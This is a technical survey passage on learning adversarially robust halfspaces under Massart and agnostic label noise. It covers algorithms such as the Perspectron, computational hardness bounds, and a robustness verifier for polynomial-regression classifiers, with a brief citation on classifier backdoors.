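When η = 0, this is a hinge loss. To see what the second slope does, let z be the score w·x multiplied by the unflipped label. If z exceeds γ, raising it further increases the loss on a flipped label at rate (1 − η)/γ and lowers the loss on an unflipped one at rate η/γ. Flipped labels have probability η and unflipped ones 1 − η, so the two effects cancel. The expected loss at x, measured from its lowest value, is then

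- zero when z ≥ γ;
- (1 − η)(1 − 2η)(1 − z/γ) when z is between −γ and γ;
- larger still when z < −γ.

The vector w* attains the minimum loss at every point. At any point with z ≤ γ/2, the loss exceeds this minimum by at least (1 − η)(1 − 2η)/2, so a w with nearly minimal average loss has only a small fraction of such points. If its average loss is within α(1 − 2η)/2 of the minimum, its robust error at radius γ/2 is at most η + α.

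Stochastic gradient descent finds such a w in polynomial time. With η = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the standard bound requires about 280,000 examples. The radius can also be raised to (1 − c)γ, which is closer to γ. A vulnerable point then adds c(1 − η)(1 − 2η) to the loss instead, so the number of examples grows like 1/c².

The paper sets the gentler slope slightly above η. With that choice, its argument requires on the order of 1/γ⁴ examples, although the bound in the theorem's proof is 1/γ². Setting the slope to exactly η, as above, gives 1/γ².

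### Noise rates that vary from point to point

Under Massart noise, the probability of a label flip can vary between points, up to η. This makes learning harder, even though there is less noise than before. At a point with flip rate η(x) < η, the two effects no longer cancel, and the loss keeps falling at rate (η − η(x))/γ as the score grows. Cleaner points can therefore pull w towards themselves at the expense of noisier ones.

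For example, suppose η = 0.3 and every unflipped label is +1. Half the data are at (0, 1), where labels never flip, and half are at (0.28, −0.96), where 30% of them do. The unit vector halfway between the two points has margin 0.14 on both and a standard error of 15%. But with γ = 0.14, the loss above is smallest at about w = (0.93, 0.37), which puts the noisy point on the wrong side and has a standard error of 35%.

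Two groups independently found an efficient remedy, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, and Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*. Both start from the loss

(1[sign(w·x) ≠ y] − η)·|w·x|,

where the bracket 1[·] is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. This loss is convex, but it counts a mistake near the hyperplane for very little. Dividing it by |w·x| would give exactly the 0-1 loss minus a constant, which is not convex. The algorithms divide by the value of |w·x| under the current w and hold that value fixed during the step, so each step still uses a convex loss. Because |w·x| may be tiny, they also prevent the divisor from falling below a multiple of γ.

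The Perspectron, the version by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, adds a multiple of yx/(|w·x| + γ) to w for each new example. The multiple is proportional to 1 − η if the current w mislabels the example and to η otherwise. At w = (0.93, 0.37), the noisy group is closer to the hyperplane than the clean group, and its average pull on w is nearly three times as strong, so w turns back towards the noisy group.

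Both algorithms reach a standard error of η + α with about 1/(γ²α²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, that expression equals 40,000. The best earlier efficient method needed about 1/(γ⁴α³), which equals 80 million at the same values. A learner with unlimited computing time would need only about 1/(γ²α), or 2,000. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/α², even when every label is equally likely to be flipped.

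There is similar evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve an error below η in general, although the best halfspace's error is the average flip rate, which may be much lower. In the example, η is 30% and the average flip rate is 15%.

These theorems require w* to have margin γ on every point, but they guarantee only a low standard error for the learned w, not a margin. In the example, once the noisy group is on the correct side of the hyperplane, its average contribution to the Perspectron's update is zero, however close it is. The clean group, meanwhile, keeps pulling w towards itself. Nothing in the update rule keeps the noisy group at a distance, and if it ends up almost on the hyperplane, a small perturbation can change the classifier's predictions on half the data. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* left robust learning under Massart noise for future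 work in 2020, and the 2025 guarantees do not settle it.

### Arbitrary labels and the relaxed goal

In the agnostic setting, the labels need not follow any halfspace. OPT denotes the lowest robust error of any halfspace through the origin at radius γ. The natural goal is to find a halfspace with robust error at most OPT + α at the same radius.

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* shows that matching the radius exactly is hard. For l∞ perturbations of size 1/2, no proper learner can guarantee an error of even a constant multiple of OPT, plus α, in time polynomial in d and 1/α, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. The proof embeds an ordinary learning problem, with no margin requirement, in a robust one. It gives every example an extra coordinate that can add 1/2 to the margin, and includes many copies of another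 example that stop the learner from putting more weight on that coordinate. The required margin of 1/2 cancels the extra coordinate's contribution exactly, so the original coordinates alone must put the original examples on the correct side. If the required margin were slightly smaller, the remaining contribution could make up for small mistakes and the construction would fail.

The paper therefore relaxes the goal in two ways. The adversary's radius is ε = (1 − ν)γ, slightly smaller than the radius that defines OPT, and the error may exceed OPT by a factor 1 + δ:

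err_ε(w, 0) ≤ (1 + δ)·OPT + α.

Here δ is a small positive number, not a perturbation.

### Guessing which examples to trust

The algorithm for this goal relies on an online learner, which receives examples one at a time and adjusts w after each mistake, defined here as a margin of at most ε. The adversarial perceptron is one such learner. If some halfspace has margin above γ on every example the perceptron receives, the perceptron makes at most M mistakes, where M is the limit on updates given above, of order 1/(ν²γ²). The paper uses a method by Claudio Gentile with a mistake bound of the same order.

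With arbitrary labels, there may be no halfspace that fits all the training examples. The best halfspace, w*, fits all but a fraction OPT of them. If the online learner received only examples that w* fits, it would stop making mistakes after M rounds. These examples are not known in advance, so the algorithm guesses which ones they are.

1. Give the online learner the list of examples chosen so far, which is empty at first, and obtain its current w.
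2. Find all the training examples on which w has margin at most ε. If there are none, return w.
3. Otherwise toss a coin. On heads, return w.
4. On tails, pick one of those examples at random, add it to the list and go back to the first step. Stop after M + 1 rounds.

Suppose OPT is 5% on the training set, δ is 0.1, and the current w fails on 8% of the examples. w* also gets at most five-eighths of these failures wrong, so a random choice among them is good with probability at least 3/8. As w improves, good choices become rarer. When w fails on just over 5.5% of the examples, the limit of acceptable error, the probability may be as low as 1 in 11.

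In general, while w's error exceeds (1 + δ)·OPT, a random choice is good with probability at least δ/(1 + δ) ≥ δ/2. The algorithm continues on half of its coin flips, so each round makes a good choice and continues with probability at least δ/4. The mistake bound guarantees that w becomes accurate before the algorithm makes M + 1 good choices. Once w is accurate, the algorithm returns it with probability 1/2. A single run therefore succeeds with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1).

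Repeating the run a few times (4/δ)^(M+1) times and keeping the w with the fewest robust training errors makes success likely. Since M is of order 1/(ν²γ²), the total time is

(1/δ)^O(1/(ν²γ²)) · poly(d/α),

where poly(d/α) stands for a fixed power of d/α. The dimension enters only through that factor, and the number of examples, of order 1/(α²ν²γ²), does not depend on d at all.

The exponential factor is enormous even for moderate margins. At γ = 0.1, 1/γ² is 100, and 2^100 is about 10³⁰. The actual constants make the number of runs larger still. With ε = 0.05, the perceptron's mistake bound is 441, and guaranteeing even twice the lowest error (δ = 1) would take about 10²⁶⁶ runs by this analysis. With ν = δ = 0.1, the number of runs has about 19,000 digits. The algorithm shows what is possible in principle when γ is fixed and d grows, but it is too slow to use in practice.

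### Why a proper learner cannot do much better

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) had already proved an almost matching lower bound in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*. Any proper learner within a constant factor of OPT needs time 2^((1/γ)^(2−o(1))), up to polynomial factors, even if the learner's own halfspace only needs a low standard error. The bound assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm, even a randomised one, can solve 3SAT in less than exponential time. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables.

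The square in the exponent comes from the length of w. A related problem is to choose k vertices of a graph so that every two are joined by an edge. The proof gives each vertex a coordinate and sets the k chosen coordinates to 1/√k and the rest to zero, so that w has length 1. For each pair of vertices without an edge, it adds an example that tests whether both are chosen. Their coordinates sum to 2/√k if both are chosen and to at most 1/√k otherwise. The largest possible margin γ is therefore of order 1/√k, so k is of order 1/γ². For the constant-factor bound, the n variables of a 3SAT problem replace the k vertices, so time exponential in n becomes time exponential in roughly 1/γ².

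Accepting a larger error reduces the running time. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a proper algorithm with error at most C·OPT + α, whose running time is a fixed power of d times (1/α)^(1/(Cγ)²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At γ = 0.1, raising C from 1 to 5 lowers 1/(Cγ)² from 100 to 4. With small changes in the constants, the error bound also holds at radius 0.99γ. When C is about 1/γ, the perceptron reaches a standard error of about OPT/γ in polynomial time.

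Improper learners, which may output something other than a halfspace, can be faster. The best ones that Diakonikolas and colleagues cite take time exponential in 1/γ rather than 1/γ², up to logarithmic factors. They also need a number of examples exponential in 1/γ, and they guarantee low error only on unperturbed examples. In 2020 it was still unknown whether improper learners could achieve the relaxed robust goal much faster.

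For l∞ perturbations, with data in the l∞ unit ball, the mistake bound gains a factor of log d. Substituting this bound for M in (1/δ)^M gives d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)), so the exponent of d now grows with 1/γ². The following table omits constants, polynomial factors, and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Learner | Error it controls | Growth of running time | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
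| Proper, l2 | Robust | 2^(1/γ²) | 2^100 | 2^10,000 |
| Improper, l2 | Standard | 2^(1/γ) | 2^10 | 2^100 |
| Proper, l∞ | Robust | d^(1/γ²) | d^100 | d^10,000 |

*The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* proves that the dependence on d in the last row is unavoidable if even approximate solutions to 3SAT take exponential time, which is a stronger version of the exponential time hypothesis. Under this assumption, for a small enough constant ν, no proper learner can stay within a factor 1.5 of OPT in time f(1/γ)·d^(o(1/γ²))·poly(1/α), whatever the function f.

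The proof uses examples that add up all k chosen weights with random signs, because tests of only a few coordinates have too small a margin. Under l∞ perturbations, the absolute weights must sum to at most 1, so each chosen coordinate has a weight of only about 1/k, and a test of two of them has a margin of about 1/k. Adding all k with random signs typically gives a score of about 1/√k. The proof leaves open whether learning becomes easier when ε is well below γ, or when the error may exceed 2·OPT.

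### Gaussian inputs are too long for these bounds

The bounds above are for data in the unit ball. Rescaling standard normal data to that size turns a radius of ε into ε/√d, so 1/γ² becomes about d/ε² and the proper l2 algorithm takes time exponential in d/ε². The last column of the table corresponds to d = 10,000 and a radius of about 1. Lange and Vasilyan describe the rescaled running times as exponential in √d, which fits the improper learners in the table better than the proper ones.

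The lower bound does not carry over to Gaussian data, because its hard examples are far from Gaussian. For isotropic log-concave inputs, a proper learner can achieve near-optimal robust error by minimizing standard error alone, because every halfspace has boundary mass O(ε). If opt is the lowest standard error of any halfspace, then a halfspace with standard error at most opt + α has robust error at most opt + α + O(ε).

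Minimising standard error with arbitrary labels is still slow. For Gaussian inputs, the best proper learner that Lange and Vasilyan cite, from 2021, takes time d^O(1/α⁴). For general log-concave inputs, they knew of no proper learner faster than exponential in d. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals*, mentioned earlier, is a later paper on that case. The fastest method, polynomial regression, takes time d^Õ(1/α²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the 2021 learner takes time d^10,000 and polynomial regression takes d^100.

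### Why polynomial regression can be fragile

Polynomial regression finds the polynomial p of degree about 1/α² that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|, then outputs sign(p(x) − t) for some threshold t. Under these input distributions, a polynomial of that degree can approximate any halfspace closely enough. The running time grows with the number of coefficients, which is about d raised to the degree.

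If p(x) is between −1 and 1 and a threshold t is drawn uniformly from that range, sign(p(x) − t) differs from y with probability |p(x) − y|/2. So rounding p(x) at some threshold gives a standard error of at most half the average of |p(x) − y|.

Regression's guarantee doesn't limit how close the points can be to the curved boundary p(x) = t. The sign of a product of 100 coordinates, the earlier example of a fragile classifier, has degree 100, which is exactly the degree regression allows at α = 0.1. Regression won't necessarily return a classifier this fragile, but its guarantee doesn't rule one out.

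### Making the polynomial robust

Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm adds three steps to polynomial regression and keeps its running time. It assumes isotropic log-concave inputs with tails at least as light as a normal distribution's. Its output has standard error at most opt + O(α) and boundary mass O(ε + α).

The first step adds two constraints to the regression. One limits the noise sensitivity, which is the probability that small Gaussian noise changes the label of a random point. The other limits the share of isolated points, those whose label changes under most noise draws. The algorithm uses convex forms of both constraints, so the regression remains a convex program. The constraints do not reduce accuracy, because the polynomials that approximate halfspaces already satisfy them.

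The second step chooses the thresholds. A random threshold t gives a low error, a low noise sensitivity and few isolated points on average, but perhaps no single t gives all three at once, so the algorithm uses a weighted mixture of thresholds. Since there are only three quantities to control, four thresholds are enough by Carathéodory's theorem, and the algorithm finds them by linear programming. To turn the mixture into one classifier, it picks a random direction, cuts the space into four parallel slabs with probabilities equal to the weights, and uses one threshold in each. Averaging over about 1/α² random thresholds would be simpler, but the cuts between that many slabs would leave too many points near a boundary.

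The last step is a local corrector, which works much like randomized smoothing. At each x, it estimates how often random noise changes the polynomial classifier's label and switches the label if this happens too often. By the smoothing bound of Cohen and colleagues, if noise with standard deviation ε in each coordinate changes the label at x with probability below Φ(−1), or about 0.16, then the majority label is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around x. By Markov's inequality, the share of points that fail this condition is at most about 6.3 times the noise sensitivity. For a halfspace through the origin and Gaussian data, the noise sensitivity is about 0.32ε, so a polynomial classifier with the same noise sensitivity would have a boundary mass of at most about 2ε after smoothing. The corrector changes few labels because few points are isolated from others with the same label.

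The corrected classifier is not a halfspace, and it is slow to use as well as to train. Fixing the random draws in advance makes its output deterministic, but guaranteeing good behaviour at every x then takes so many draws that labelling a single point also takes time d^Õ(1/α²). The robust error is at most opt + O(ε + α), which is somewhat weaker than a guarantee of small excess robust error because the term proportional to ε does not shrink with more data or a smaller α. A proper learner with standard error opt + α has a bound of the same form.

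### Checking robustness without trusting the trainer

A user who buys a trained model may want to check that it is robust. Lange and Vasilyan cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) on hidden backdoors, which let a model's trainer change its output with small, planned perturbations. In general, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a robust one.

Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm outputs classifiers of a known form, so their robustness can be tested. The verifier takes a classifier and a point x, and always rejects if a perturbation of length at most ε can change the classifier's label for x. If the classifier comes from their algorithm, the verifier accepts all but an O(ε + α) fraction of points. The verifier doesn't check the standard error, so the user has to trust the trainer about it or measure it on fresh labelled data.

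This result assumes P = BPP, the widely held conjecture that randomness adds no power to polynomial-time computation. Without the conjecture, a user who carries out part of the construction can still verify robustness, with a small chance that the test is unsound. A true halfspace requires neither the conjecture nor the construction, because the user can verify robustness at x by computing its distance to the boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖.

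### Limits on faster learning from Gaussian inputs

The running time d^Õ(1/α²) is probably close to the best possible. Lange and Vasilyan point to a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages.

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace through the origin with standard error at most opt + 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) when inputs are standard normal. This holds for any constant c > 0, and opt here refers to halfspaces through the origin. An earlier result covered only halfspaces with offsets. Standard error is robust error at ε = 0, so the same limit applies to any robust learner that works at every radius.

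The proof assumes that Learning With Errors, the problem of telling noisy linear equations with a secret solution from random ones, takes nearly exponential time. It turns the equations into Gaussian points. If the equations have a secret solution, the points' labels follow a noisy square wave along a secret direction, and the halfspace facing that direction does slightly better than guessing, whereas no halfspace does if the equations are random. An accurate enough learner could therefore tell the two cases apart.

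These limits apply to errors close to opt, and allowing a constant factor again makes a large difference to the computing time. Lange and Vasilyan cite a polynomial-time proper learner for halfspaces through the origin that reaches O(opt) + α under log-concave inputs, and another that reaches (1 + c)·opt + α under Gaussian inputs for any constant c > 0. Both learners return halfspaces, so the boundary mass is O(ε) without any correction.
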